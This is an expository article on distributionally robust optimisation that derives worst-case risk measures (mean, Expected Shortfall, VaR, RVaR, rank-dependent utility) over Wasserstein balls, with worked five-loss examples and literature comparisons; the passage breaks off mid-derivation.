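# Optimising a risk measure against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball

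## The min-max problem and its ingredients

Distributionally robust optimisation is a method for making decisions when the probabilities are in doubt. The decision maker has a model that gives each available decision a probability distribution of losses, but she knows it rests on limited data or convenient assumptions. She therefore looks for the decision whose risk is lowest under the worst distribution in a set around the model's own. This set is often a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution she could reach from the model's by moving probability mass a limited average distance. The risk measure represents her dislike of large losses whose probabilities she knows, and the ball represents her distrust of those probabilities.

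A small control problem shows what can go wrong without the second kind. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) considers a system that costs a fixed amount per unit of time while it is on and earns 1 for each arrival during that time. The operator doesn't know the distribution of arrival times and has only records of past arrivals. If she treats the records as the distribution, her best policy is to switch the system on only at the recorded instants, since she then catches every arrival and pays for almost no running time. But if future arrivals come even slightly earlier or later, the system is off and she earns nothing. Letting the arrival times shift within a Wasserstein ball fixes this problem. In the paper's one numerical test, with ten recorded paths of about ten arrivals each, the robust policy kept the system on for whole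 intervals and came fairly close to the policy that is optimal under the true process.

This extreme failure has a common cause. Some estimated risks are too high and others too low, so choosing the decision with the smallest estimate favours decisions whose risk is underestimated. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) note in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric* that a decision tuned to one dataset often performs disappointingly on another, even when both come from the same distribution. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) list the names that different fields use for this effect: the optimizer's curse, error maximisation, optimisation bias and overfitting.

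To state the robust problem, write $G_a$ for the distribution that the model gives to the loss from decision $a$. This is the reference distribution, the centre of the ball. Write $\rho$ for the risk measure, $W_p$ for the Wasserstein distance of order $p$, and $\varepsilon$ for the radius. The decision maker solves

$$\min_{a}\ \sup_{F:\ W_p(F,\,G_a)\le \varepsilon}\ \rho(F).$$

The problem can be seen as a game between two players. The decision maker chooses $a$, and an adversary then chooses $F$ from the ball to make the risk as large as possible. The adversary's choice is the inner problem (Kuhn and colleagues call it "nature's subproblem") and the decision maker's is the outer problem. The adversary is a device for finding how bad the risk could be, given how far the decision maker distrusts her model, and using it doesn't require believing that the world is hostile. At $\varepsilon=0$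 the ball contains only $G_a$, and the problem reduces to ordinary risk minimisation.

### The risk measure

All losses count as positive, so a larger number is worse. Most of the theory works with the quantile function of the loss,

$$F^{-1}(u)=\inf\{x: F(x)\ge u\},\qquad 0<u<1,$$

the smallest level that the loss stays within with probability at least $u$. A distortion risk measure starts from the probabilities of exceeding each level and reweights them with an increasing function $h$ that has $h(0)=0$ and $h(1)=1$. For a non-negative loss it is $\rho(F)=\int_0^\infty h(1-F(x))\,dx$, which is the mean when $h(t)=t$. Where $h$ is smooth enough, set $\psi(u)=h'(1-u)$. Then $h(1-F(x))$ equals the integral of $\psi(u)$ over all $u$ above $F(x)$, and exchanging the order of integration gives

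$$\rho(F)=\int_0^1 \psi(u)\,F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

The same formula holds for losses that can be negative. The risk is thus a weighted average of the quantiles, where the function $\psi$ sets the weight on each quantile, from the best outcomes ($u$ near 0) to the worst ($u$ near 1).

| Risk measure | Distortion $h(t)$ | Weight $\psi(u)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $t$ | 1 everywhere |
| Expected Shortfall, level $\alpha$ | $\min\{t/(1-\alpha),\,1\}$ | $1/(1-\alpha)$ for $u>\alpha$, otherwise 0 |
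| Range Value-at-Risk, levels $\alpha<\beta$ | 0 up to $1-\beta$, then linear, 1 from $1-\alpha$ | $1/(\beta-\alpha)$ for $\alpha<u\le\beta$, otherwise 0 |
| Value-at-Risk, level $\alpha$ | jumps from 0 to 1 at $1-\alpha$ | no function: all weight sits at $u=\alpha$ |

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is a single quantile, $F^{-1}(\alpha)$. Expected Shortfall (ES), also called Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), averages the quantiles at levels above $\alpha$. Range Value-at-Risk (RVaR) averages only the quantiles between two levels so, like VaR, it does not depend on the most extreme tail.

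The calculations throughout use a small example in which the model gives equal probability to the losses 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3.5, with mean 1.9. At level 0.6, ES is the average of the worst two fifths of the distribution, the losses 3 and 3.5, which is 3.25. The adversary chooses a distribution from the Wasserstein ball of order $p=2$ and radius $\varepsilon=0.5$ around the model.

Wozabal (2011), in *Robustifying Convex Risk Measures*, also writes ES as the largest expected loss over all reweightings that multiply no outcome's probability by more than $1/(1-\alpha)$. In the example that limit is 2.5, so the worst reweighting raises the probabilities of the losses 3 and 3.5 from 0.2 to 0.5 each, drops the other three losses, and gives 3.25 again. Minimising ES is therefore already a min-max problem, against an adversary who can change the probabilities within a fixed limit. The Wasserstein ball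 adds a second adversary who can change the losses themselves.

If $\psi$ never decreases, worse outcomes never count for less than better ones, and the risk measure is called spectral. Spectral risk measures include the mean and ES, but not VaR or RVaR. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory of worst-case risk on this class. A still wider family, the distortion riskmetrics, does not require $h$ to be increasing, so it includes measures of spread. For instance, the expected absolute difference between two independent draws of the loss has the weight $4u-2$, which is negative for the better half of outcomes because raising a low loss narrows the spread.

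Rank-dependent expected utility (RDEU) transforms the outcomes as well as the probabilities. For losses it reads

$$\rho(F)=\int_0^1\psi(u)\,v\big(F^{-1}(u)\big)\,du,$$

where $v$ is non-decreasing and convex, so that each further unit of loss hurts at least as much as the one before. Jaimungal, Pesenti and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, state it for gains with a concave utility $U$, which corresponds to $v(x)=-U(-x)$. With $v(x)=x$ it reduces to a distortion risk measure, and with $\psi=1$ to ordinary expected utility with the sign reversed. Most of their experiments take $v(x)=x$ and a weight of 7.5 on the worst tenth of outcomes, 2.5 on the best tenth and zero in between. An investor with that weight fears ruin and chases windfalls at the same time, a combination that no non-decreasing $\psi$ can express.

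### The distance and the ball

Picture two distributions as two piles of sand. A transport plan says how much sand goes from each place in the first pile to each place in the second. Formally it is a joint distribution $\pi$ whose marginals are the two distributions. If moving a unit of mass by a distance $d$ costs $d^p$, with $p\ge1$, the Wasserstein distance is the $p$-th root of the cost of the cheapest plan:

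$$W_p(F,G)=\inf_{\pi}\left(\int |x-y|^p\,\pi(dx,dy)\right)^{1/p}.$$

In several dimensions, finding the cheapest plan is an optimisation problem of its own. On the real line the answer is explicit. The cheapest plan sends each quantile of one distribution to the same quantile of the other, so that

$$W_p(F,G)^p=\int_0^1\big|G^{-1}(u)-F^{-1}(u)\big|^p\,du.$$

To see why, take two starting points $x_1\le x_2$ and two destinations $y_1\le y_2$, each with the same mass. Pairing equal ranks gives the displacements $x_1-y_1$ and $x_2-y_2$, while crossing the pairs gives $x_1-y_2$ and $x_2-y_1$. The two displacements have the same sum in either case, but the uncrossed ones lie between the crossed ones. Since $|d|^p$ is convex, the crossed pairing costs at least as much. Removing a crossing therefore never raises a plan's cost, and a plan with no crossings pairs equal ranks. For example, moving mass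 from the points 0 and 1 to the points 1 and 2 costs $1+1=2$ with equal ranks and $p=2$, while the crossed plan (0 to 2, with 1 staying put) costs 4. At $p=1$ both plans cost 2.

Two random variables are comonotone if they rise and fall together, so that equal ranks are paired. Computing the formula amounts to sorting. Jaimungal and colleagues estimate the distance between two samples of equal size by reordering one to match the ranks of the other and averaging the $p$-th powers of the differences.

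The radius has the units of the loss. In the five-loss example, a radius of 0.5 is the distance between the model and a second distribution in which every loss is 0.5 higher. The order $p$ determines how the adversary can move mass within that radius. When $p=1$, moving a tenth of the mass by 10 units and moving all of it by 1 unit both give a distance of 1. When $p=2$, the concentrated move gives a distance of about 3.2 and the even one still gives 1. A higher order therefore places a tighter limit on how far the adversary can move a small mass, and so on how severe it can make a rare catastrophe.

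On the line, a Wasserstein ball is an ordinary $L^p$ ball of functions around $G^{-1}$, restricted to non-decreasing functions because only those can be quantile functions. A distortion risk is linear in the quantile function. Averaging two distributions by mixing them gives a different result from averaging their quantile functions. For example, mixing a sure loss of 0 with a sure loss of 2 gives an equal chance of losing 0 or 2, while averaging their quantile functions gives a sure loss of 1. Gao and colleagues work with whichever representation, distributions or quantile functions, makes the set of admissible distributions convex. They therefore use quantile functions for Wasserstein balls on the line and distributions for sets that limit relative entropy.

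### Who moves first, and what the ball surrounds

The decision maker chooses $a$ before the adversary picks $F$, so the adversary can choose $F$ to make that decision as risky as possible. This order can affect the risk she faces. Suppose there are two decisions and two candidate distributions. The first decision has risk 1 under the first distribution and 3 under the second, and the other decision has these numbers reversed. The decision maker faces a risk of 3 if she moves first, whichever decision she makes, but only 1 if the adversary has to move first, because she can then choose the better decision for that distribution.

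The order of minimisation and maximisation does not matter when a saddle point exists, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, recall Sion's theorem, the standard way to prove that one exists. Besides some continuity and compactness, the theorem requires the risk to be quasi-convex in the decision and quasi-concave in the distribution. It also requires a set of distributions that does not depend on the decision. In the problem above, the ball is centred on $G_a$, so the adversary's options are defined only once $a$ is chosen.

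Whether the ball moves with the decision $a$ depends on which distribution it surrounds. In most applications the loss $L(a,Z)$ depends on several risk factors $Z$, such as the returns of the assets in a portfolio. An input ball surrounds the joint distribution of the factors, so it stays fixed as $a$ changes. The adversary chooses another joint distribution in the ball, which determines the distribution of the loss. Wozabal uses an input ball for his portfolio problem, as do Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn in their work with sampled data. An output ball surrounds the distribution of the loss itself, so it moves with $a$, and the adversary distorts that distribution directly. Jaimungal and colleagues use an output ball and point out the contrast with the earlier literature.

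Input and output balls can give very different worst cases for the same decision. If someone pays a premium of 10 to remove a risk entirely, her loss is 10 whatever the distribution of the risk factors, so an input ball adds nothing to it. An output ball of radius $\varepsilon$ still contains a sure loss of $10+\varepsilon$. If an investor doubles every position, any shift in returns that an input ball permits moves her loss twice as far, whereas an output ball of fixed radius allows the same shift in loss as before. The allowance therefore depends on exposure under an input ball but not under an output ball with a common radius, and this difference helps determine whether robustness changes the decision at all.

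The output ball is simpler to work with. The inner problem involves only one distribution on the line, so the quantile formula applies no matter how many factors there are or how complicated the formula $L$ is. The drawback is that the adversary may choose a loss distribution that no distribution of the factors could produce. Jaimungal and colleagues can limit this by restricting the adversary to losses of a given form, which in their examples is the output of a neural network applied to the original loss.

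### Other ways to draw the set

A moment set contains every distribution with given values of certain moments, typically the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, and the adversary may choose even the least realistic of them. For example, the distribution that attains Chebyshev's bound, which Kuhn and colleagues write out, puts mass $1/(2k^2)$ at $k$ standard deviations above the mean, the same mass at $k$ standard deviations below it, and the rest at the mean. Real demand or returns rarely look like that, but no amount of data about their shape removes this distribution from the set. The adversary also cannot change the mean at all. Gao and Kleywegt call it a "curious assumption" that someone would know certain moments exactly and nothing else. Later versions let the moments vary within a confidence region, so they no longer assume exact knowledge,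 but they still use only information about the moments.

Divergence sets are balls too, but they compare probabilities point by point. The best known uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy,

$$\mathrm{KL}(F,G)=\int \log\frac{dF}{dG}\,dF,$$

which is infinite as soon as $F$ gives positive probability to something that $G$ rules out. The adversary can only reweight outcomes that the model already considers possible. In the five-loss example, a KL adversary can make the loss of 3.5 as likely as the radius permits but can never produce a loss of 3.6. A Wasserstein adversary can.

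The restriction matters most when the reference distribution is a sample. If the true distribution is continuous, it gives probability zero to the finite set of observed values, so its divergence from the sample is infinite. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude that a KL ball of any radius around the data contains the true distribution with probability zero. A Wasserstein ball contains both discrete and continuous distributions, and with a suitable radius it contains the true distribution with high confidence. Pflug and Pohl exclude relative entropy from their review because the sample does not converge to the true distribution in relative entropy.

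Reversing the two arguments, to $\mathrm{KL}(G,F)\le r$, produces the opposite fault. Suppose the adversary keeps a share $1-\delta$ of the model's distribution and moves the remaining $\delta$ to losses that have zero probability under the model. The divergence is then $-\log(1-\delta)$, wherever the mass goes. With $r=0.1$, the adversary can move about 9.5 per cent of the mass to an arbitrarily large loss, so the worst-case mean is infinite unless the losses are bounded. In a Wasserstein ball, the adversary can move at most $(\varepsilon/d)^p$ of the mass a distance $d$. With $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, at most 0.25 per cent can move 10 units.

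Divergences don't account for how close two outcomes are to each other. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with histograms of grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. They compare a reference photograph that has lost some contrast with the true photograph and with a version so dark that the details vanish. In KL divergence, the true image is farther from the reference (5.05) than the dark one is (2.33), so any ball around the reference that contains the true image also contains the dark one. In Wasserstein distance of order 1, the true image is closer, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one.

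*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) treats the freedom to leave the reference's support as the crucial advantage of the Wasserstein ball. That seems right when the model is a sample or a rough fit, but it is less clear when the possible outcomes are known. If a bond either pays or defaults, with a recovery fixed by contract, only the probabilities are in doubt, and guarding against intermediate payments is needlessly cautious. The Wasserstein ball also needs a meaningful distance between outcomes, and without explicit constraints it can contain impossible ones, such as negative demand. Divergences also have statistical merits. Kuhn and colleagues report that balls in the reversed divergence give the least conservative confidence bounds on an expected loss as the sample grows.

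### Origins

The usual starting point is Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*. Scarf considers how much of an item to buy ahead of uncertain demand when the buyer knows only the mean and variance of demand. The worst-case distribution puts all its probability on two points. Gao and Kleywegt report that later work found the resulting order quantity performs poorly under more plausible demand distributions.

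Economists arrived at the same criterion by studying preferences. In their 1989 paper on maxmin expected utility, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices between uncertain prospects satisfy certain axioms exactly when the person ranks prospects by their lowest expected utility over a closed, convex set of probability distributions. One axiom, uncertainty aversion, says that someone indifferent between two prospects likes a blend of them at least as much as either one. Another weakens the classical independence axiom so that it applies only to blends with a sure prospect. The theorem provides a rationale for the min-max rule, but it leaves the set to the person's tastes and beliefs and gives no reason for it to be a ball.

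According to Pflug and Pohl, *Ambiguity in Portfolio Selection* (Georg Pflug and David Wozabal, 2007) was the first paper to use Wasserstein balls in this role. Its adversary could change only the probabilities of the observed data points, so, like a KL adversary, it could not put probability on outcomes outside the sample. Later work let the adversary move the points. Wozabal's follow-up, whose journal version appeared in 2014, allowed any joint distribution of asset losses within the ball and treated a broad class of convex risk measures. For many common risk measures, he solved the inner problem in closed form, with the worst-case risk equal to the nominal risk plus a penalty proportional to the radius.

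## The worst-case distribution when bad outcomes get more weight

Wozabal's closed form for the worst-case risk is the nominal risk plus a penalty proportional to the radius. It takes only a few lines to derive when there is a single uncertain loss and the risk measure is spectral, so that its weight function $\psi$ never decreases. The derivation also gives the worst-case distribution, which can be more useful than the worst-case risk because a risk manager can judge whether the distribution is plausible.

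### Hölder's inequality and the shift that attains it

Fix the decision and write $G$ for the reference distribution. Describe any other distribution $F$ by how far it moves each quantile, $r(u)=F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)$. The risk is linear in the quantile function, so

$$\rho(F)=\rho(G)+\int_0^1\psi(u)\,r(u)\,du,$$

and $F$ lies in the ball when $\int_0^1|r(u)|^p\,du\le\varepsilon^p$. The adversary has a limited budget of movement and must spread it over the ranks $u$ to make the weighted total as large as possible. She must also keep $G^{-1}+r$ non-decreasing.

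Leave that last requirement aside for a moment and take $p>1$. Hölder's inequality bounds the gain:

$$\int_0^1\psi\,r\,du\;\le\;\|\psi\|_q\,\|r\|_p\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|\psi\|_q,\qquad \|\psi\|_q=\Big(\int_0^1|\psi(u)|^q\,du\Big)^{1/q},\quad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

No distribution in the ball can have a risk above $\rho(G)+\varepsilon\|\psi\|_q$. To see how the adversary reaches this level, compare what she gains and spends at each rank. Moving the quantile at $u$ a little further up adds risk at the rate $\psi(u)$ and uses up budget at the rate $p\,r(u)^{p-1}$. If the ratio of the two differed between ranks, she could do better by shifting movement from one to the other. So $r^{p-1}$ must be proportional to $\psi$, which makes $r$ proportional to $\psi^{1/(p-1)}=\psi^{q-1}$. Scaling this to fit the budget gives

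$$(F^*)^{-1}(u)=G^{-1}(u)+\varepsilon\left(\frac{\psi(u)}{\|\psi\|_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

The shift uses the whole budget: $(q-1)p=q$, so $\int r^p\,du=\varepsilon^p\int\psi^q\,du\,/\,\|\psi\|_q^q=\varepsilon^p$. It adds $\varepsilon\int\psi^q\,du\,/\,\|\psi\|_q^{q-1}=\varepsilon\|\psi\|_q$ to the risk, exactly the upper bound. And since $\psi$ never decreases, neither does the shift, so $(F^*)^{-1}$ is a valid quantile function and the requirement left aside costs the adversary nothing. (For VaR and RVaR, whose weights fall somewhere, this last step breaks down.) Hence

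$$\sup_{F:\,W_p(F,G)\le\varepsilon}\rho(F)=\rho(G)+\varepsilon\,\|\psi\|_q .$$

Equality in Hölder's inequality forces this particular shape, so for $p>1$ the worst-case distribution is unique.

Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, proved the bound for convex risk measures of a portfolio and constructed a distribution that attains it. Wozabal based his closed forms on this construction. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2021) stated the formula for distortion risk measures with concave $h$ and bounded losses. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity*, gave the maximiser for every finite order and determined when it exists. Their result doesn't require $\psi$ to be positive. Where $\psi$ is negative, the shift is $-|\psi|^{q-1}$ up to scale, so the adversary lowers the loss there.

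### What the adversary does to the five losses

In the running example (losses of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3.5, with $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$), the worst-case distribution for the mean adds 0.5 to every loss, which raises the mean from 1.9 to 2.4. Raising the largest losses by more than the others gives no advantage, because extra loss counts equally at every rank and uneven shifts produce a larger Wasserstein distance for the same increase in the mean.

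For ES at level $\alpha$, the weight function has $L^q$ norm $(1-\alpha)^{-1/p}$, and the shift works out to

$$r^*(u)=\varepsilon\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/p}\ \text{ for } u>\alpha,\qquad r^*(u)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

At level 0.6, the worst case increases ES by $0.5/\sqrt{0.4}\approx0.79$. The worst-case distribution keeps the three smaller losses unchanged and raises the top two to about 3.79 and 4.29, which takes ES from 3.25 to about 4.04. This uses the whole budget, because two fifths of the mass moves by 0.79 and $0.4\times0.79^2\approx0.25=\varepsilon^2$.

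Liu, Mao and colleagues prove a more general result that explains the factor $(1-\alpha)^{-1/p}$. If a monotone risk measure depends only on the worst share $t$ of outcomes, its worst case over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ equals the worst case of the corresponding measure of the tail over a ball of radius $\varepsilon t^{-1/p}$. ES is the mean of the tail with $t = 1-\alpha$, so robust ES is the robust mean of that tail with the larger radius. They contrast this with an adversary who can only multiply probabilities by up to some factor, which for ES means averaging over a smaller tail. With a factor of 2 in the example, the tail shrinks from two fifths to one fifth and ES rises only to 3.5, the largest loss in the model.

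At level 0.99, the penalty is ten times the radius for $p=2$ and a hundred times for $p=1$. The order $p$ therefore matters more when the risk measure puts its weight further into the tail. In the five-loss example, the worst-case ES is 4.50 at $p=1$, 4.04 at $p=2$, 3.88 at $p=4$ and 3.75 in the limit $p=\infty$, where the adversary can move no outcome by more than $\varepsilon$.

A weight that rises smoothly instead turns the five loss points into a continuous worst-case distribution. Take $\psi(u)=2u$, whose risk is the expected value of the larger of two independent draws of the loss. The nominal value is 2.62 and the norm $\|\psi\|_2$ is $2/\sqrt3$, so the worst case is about 3.20. The loss at rank $u$ moves up by $0.87u$, so the shift varies within the fifth of the ranks that each loss occupies. The loss of 3.5, for example, spreads over the interval from about 4.19 to 4.37.

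The table gives the penalty per unit of radius at $p=2$ for several measures, most of them from Wozabal's list. Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Risk measure | Weight $\psi(u)$ | Penalty $\lVert\psi\rVert_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1$ | $1$ |
| ES at level $\alpha$ | $1/(1-\alpha)$ for $u>\alpha$ | $(1-\alpha)^{-1/2}$ |
| Larger of two draws | $2u$ | $2/\sqrt3\approx1.15$ |
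| Mean plus $a$ times the mean distance from the median | $1-a$ below the median, $1+a$ above | $\sqrt{1+a^2}$ |
| Wang transform, $h(t)=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(t)+\lambda)$ | $\exp(\lambda\Phi^{-1}(u)-\lambda^2/2)$ | $e^{\lambda^2/2}$ |
| Power distortion, $h(t)=t^s$ with $s\le1$ | $s(1-u)^{s-1}$ | $s/\sqrt{2s-1}$ if $s>1/2$, otherwise infinite |

In the last row, where $s=1/2$, the nominal risk of the five losses is finite, but at $p=2$ the worst case is infinite for every positive radius. The weight rises so steeply near $u=1$ that shifting even a very small part of the upper tail outward can raise the risk without limit while the distribution stays within the ball.

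None of these penalties depends on $G$, so for a fixed radius and weight, the adversary adds the same amount to the risk of every decision. This has large consequences for the outer problem. Coache and Jaimungal (2025) derive the same shift for $p=2$ in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* and observe that robustness then amounts to adding a constant to the cost.

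Adding information about the tail breaks this pattern, and it is easy to do because the objective stays linear. Gao and colleagues combine the ball with a floor on ES, for cases where a model fitted to past losses must be assessed under a harsher tail. For $p=2$, the first-order condition makes the shift a combination of two weight functions, one from the risk measure and one from the ES floor. Suppose the adversary maximises the mean of the five losses but must keep ES at level 0.6 at or above 4. The adversary then raises the top two losses by 0.75 and the other three by about 0.20, which brings the mean to 2.32. Without the floor, the mean would be 2.40 and ES would be 3.75.

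### Convex measures without a fixed weight function

For convex risk measures that are not weighted averages of quantiles with a fixed $\psi$, the counterpart of $\psi$ is a subgradient, a random variable $Z$ such that changing the loss from $X$ to $X+Y$ raises the risk by at least $E[ZY]$. Wozabal shows that for $p>1$ the closed form still holds if every subgradient, at every loss, has the same $L^q$ norm $C$. The worst-case risk is then the nominal risk plus $\varepsilon C$.

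The mean plus $\gamma$ standard deviations meets this condition at $p=2$, with $C=\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}$. For the five losses and $\gamma=1$, its value rises from 3.18 to 3.89 in the worst case. The adversary raises the loss of 3.5 by about 0.80 and lowers the loss of 0 by about 0.17, because this measure penalises spread even when it comes from a lower smallest loss. The variance fails the condition because its subgradient has norm $2\sigma$, which changes with the distribution. Its worst case is still easy to find, because the largest standard deviation in the ball is $\sigma+\varepsilon$ and so the largest variance is $\sigma^2+2\varepsilon\sigma+\varepsilon^2$. The penalty, $2\varepsilon\sigma+\varepsilon^2$, depends on the reference distribution and is no longer proportional to the radius.

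Righi (2024), in *A note on robust convex risk measures*, states the formula for all finite convex measures that depend only on the distribution, with $C$ replaced by the largest subgradient norm at the reference loss. This seems too general. Take the measure $\max\{E[X],\ \mathrm{ES}_{0.96}(X)-1\}$, a sure loss of 0 as the reference, $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$. At the reference, the mean alone attains the maximum, so the largest subgradient norm is 1 and the formula gives a worst case of 1. But the ball contains a distribution with $\mathrm{ES}_{0.96}=1/\sqrt{0.04}=5$, so the true worst case is 4. The subgradient at the reference gives only the first-order effect of a small radius. A larger ball can contain distributions where the measure is steeper, which the constant-norm condition rules out.

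### When the order is 1

At $p=1$ the conjugate exponent is $q=\infty$, and $\|\psi\|_\infty$ is the largest weight. The value formula still holds, but the worst-case distribution may not be unique or may not exist, because the constraint limits only the average distance moved and spreading the movement out does not increase the risk.

For ES at level 0.6 in the running example, the penalty is $2.5\times0.5=1.25$ and the worst case is 4.5. Raising both tail losses by 1.25 attains this worst case. So does leaving the loss of 3 alone and raising 3.5 to 6, or taking a probability mass of 0.001 from the top loss and moving it up by 500. All three distributions are at distance 0.5 from the model and have the same ES, but they would be very different stress scenarios.

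Liu, Wang and Wang show that a maximiser exists exactly when the set of ranks where $|\psi|$ equals its largest value has positive length. Their counterexample is $\psi(u)=u$, which approaches its largest value only at $u=1$. Doubling this weight again gives the expected value of the larger of two draws. If the adversary shifts the quantiles by $\varepsilon(n+1)u^n$, the distribution moves a Wasserstein distance of exactly $\varepsilon$ at $p=1$, and the gain is $2\varepsilon(n+1)/(n+2)$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, the gain is about 0.91 at $n=9$ and 0.99 at $n=99$, while the top of the distribution moves up by 5 and 50 respectively. As $n$ grows, the gain approaches 1 but never reaches it, and the moved mass goes off to infinity. Righi's proof uses a cruder version of the same idea, in which the adversary moves a mass of $1/n$ by $n\varepsilon$. At $p=2$ that move would have distance $\varepsilon\sqrt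 n$, which is outside the ball for every $n>1$.

Wozabal's condition at $p=1$ is stricter and requires the absolute value of the subgradient to be either 0 or a single constant. ES satisfies this condition, but the distance-from-the-median measure doesn't, so he defines the robust version of that measure only for $p>1$. Under the later criterion this restriction is unnecessary, because the measure puts its largest weight, $1+a$, on the whole upper half of the outcomes, and the adversary can move those.

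### Adding a convex disutility

In the rank-dependent criterion, the adversary maximises $\int\psi(u)\,v(F^{-1}(u))\,du$, where $v$ is non-decreasing and convex. The gain from moving a quantile now depends on how bad the outcome already is, so Hölder's inequality no longer gives the answer directly. Write $x(u)$ for the quantile function the adversary chooses and attach a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ to the constraint:

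$$\int_0^1\Big[\psi(u)\,v(x(u))-\lambda\,|x(u)-G^{-1}(u)|^p\Big]du+\lambda\varepsilon^p.$$

Differentiating at each rank gives the first-order condition

$$\psi(u)\,v'(x(u))=p\lambda\,|x(u)-G^{-1}(u)|^{p-1}\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(x(u)-G^{-1}(u)\big).$$

The left side is the marginal harm at rank $u$ and the right side is the marginal cost of transport. Jaimungal and colleagues have the difference between these two sides as a factor in the gradient with which they train their adversary. For $p=2$ the condition becomes

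$$x(u)=G^{-1}(u)+\frac{\psi(u)\,v'(x(u))}{2\lambda},$$

an equation to solve separately at each rank, after which one adjusts $\lambda$ until the distance equals $\varepsilon$. With $v(x)=x$ it reproduces the earlier shift, with $\lambda=\|\psi\|_2/(2\varepsilon)$. If both $\psi$ and $G^{-1}$ are non-decreasing, a higher rank has at least as much weight and starts from at least as large a loss, so the best $x(u)$ can be chosen to rise with $u$ and monotonicity again takes care of itself.

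If $v(x)=x^2$ for positive losses and 0 for negative ones, and the ES weight is at level 0.6, the condition on the tail is $2.5x=\lambda(x-G^{-1})$, so $x=\lambda G^{-1}/(\lambda-2.5)$. The adversary therefore multiplies each tail loss by a common factor instead of adding a common amount. A factor of about 1.243 ($\lambda\approx12.8$) uses up the budget and raises the tail losses from 3 and 3.5 to 3.73 and 4.35. The average squared loss in the tail rises from 10.63 to 16.40. Adding 0.79 to both losses, the best choice for plain ES, would have given 16.39. The difference is small because the two tail losses are close together, and it grows when they are far apart.

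The adversary is maximising a convex function, so a solution of the first-order condition need not be a maximum. At a given rank, it is a maximum if transport costs curve upward faster than harm does, which for $p=2$ means $\psi(u)v''(x)<2\lambda$ for all $x$. Otherwise there may be several solutions to compare. This can happen in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026), where the convex loss penalises errors in both directions. For $p>1$, pushing the error up can give one candidate and pushing it down another, and the proof compares their values. *First-order Conditions for Optimization in the Wasserstein Space* (2022) derives optimality conditions for $p=2$ directly on the space of distributions, covering multidimensional losses and risks that are not expected values.

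Whether the worst case is finite depends on how fast $v$ grows. Moving a mass $(\varepsilon/d)^p$ by a distance $d$ uses the whole budget and adds harm of roughly $\varepsilon^p\,v(d)/d^p$, before any weighting. If $v$ grows faster than the $p$-th power, the added harm is unbounded as $d$ increases. If $v$ grows like $x^k$ with $k<p$, then by Hölder's inequality the worst case is finite whenever $G$ has a finite $p$-th moment and $\psi$ has a finite $L^{p/(p-k)}$ norm. For $k=1$ that exponent is $q$, which gives the same condition on $\psi$ as the penalty in the linear case.

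At the boundary $k=p$, a bounded $\psi$ keeps the value finite, but a maximiser may not exist. Suppose the reference is a sure loss of 0, $p=2$, $\psi=1$, and $v$ is the squared excess of the loss over 1. Moving mass $(\varepsilon/d)^2$ to $d$ gives a value of $\varepsilon^2(1-1/d)^2$, which approaches $\varepsilon^2$ as $d$ grows but never reaches it, so there is no maximiser. A linear disutility at $p=1$ is also a boundary case, and mass escapes there for the same reason.

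Exponential disutility grows too fast for the worst case to be finite at any finite order $p$. The entropic risk measure, $\log E[e^{X}]$ in its simplest form, is about 2.55 for the five losses. With $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the adversary can raise it above 89 by moving 0.0025 per cent of the mass from 0 to 100, and moving less mass a greater distance raises it without limit. *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) accordingly gives a robust formula for ES at all orders from 1 to infinity, but for the entropic measure only at $p=\infty$. At that order, the adversary's best move is to raise every loss by 0.5, which raises the measure to about 3.05.

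## The worst-case distribution for Value-at-Risk and other non-convex measures

The simple shift is valid only when $\psi$ never decreases, which rules out VaR, RVaR and any measure that gives extra weight to the best outcomes. These measures are too common to ignore. Cai, Li and Mao (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization under Distorted Expectations*, note that people tend to overweight both very good and very bad outcomes. They also report demand in practice for measures between VaR, which tends to understate risk, and ES, which users often find too conservative.

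The simple shift fails for RVaR between the levels 0.4 and 0.8. For the five losses, this RVaR is the average of 2 and 3, which is 2.5, and the largest loss has no weight. With $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the shift adds 0.79 to the two losses in the average and leaves the other three unchanged, which gives 0, 1, 2.79, 3.79 and 3.5. These values decrease at the last step, so they don't form a quantile function. Sorting them produces a valid distribution, but it moves 3.79 to the fifth rank, where it has no weight, and puts 3.5 in the average instead. The adversary has used part of the budget to move a loss out of the range that RVaR averages. The resulting RVaR is 3.15, below the 3.29 that Hölder's inequality allows.

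### Projecting onto the non-decreasing functions

The requirement that quantiles never fall now has to enter the calculation. With the multiplier on the distance constraint written as $\lambda/p$, which removes a factor of $p$ later, the adversary chooses her quantile function $x(u)$ to maximise

$$\int_0^1\Big[\psi(u)\,x(u)-\frac{\lambda}{p}\,\big|x(u)-G^{-1}(u)\big|^p\Big]du+\frac{\lambda}{p}\,\varepsilon^p$$

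over non-decreasing functions $x$. For $p=2$, completing the square turns the part that depends on $x$ into

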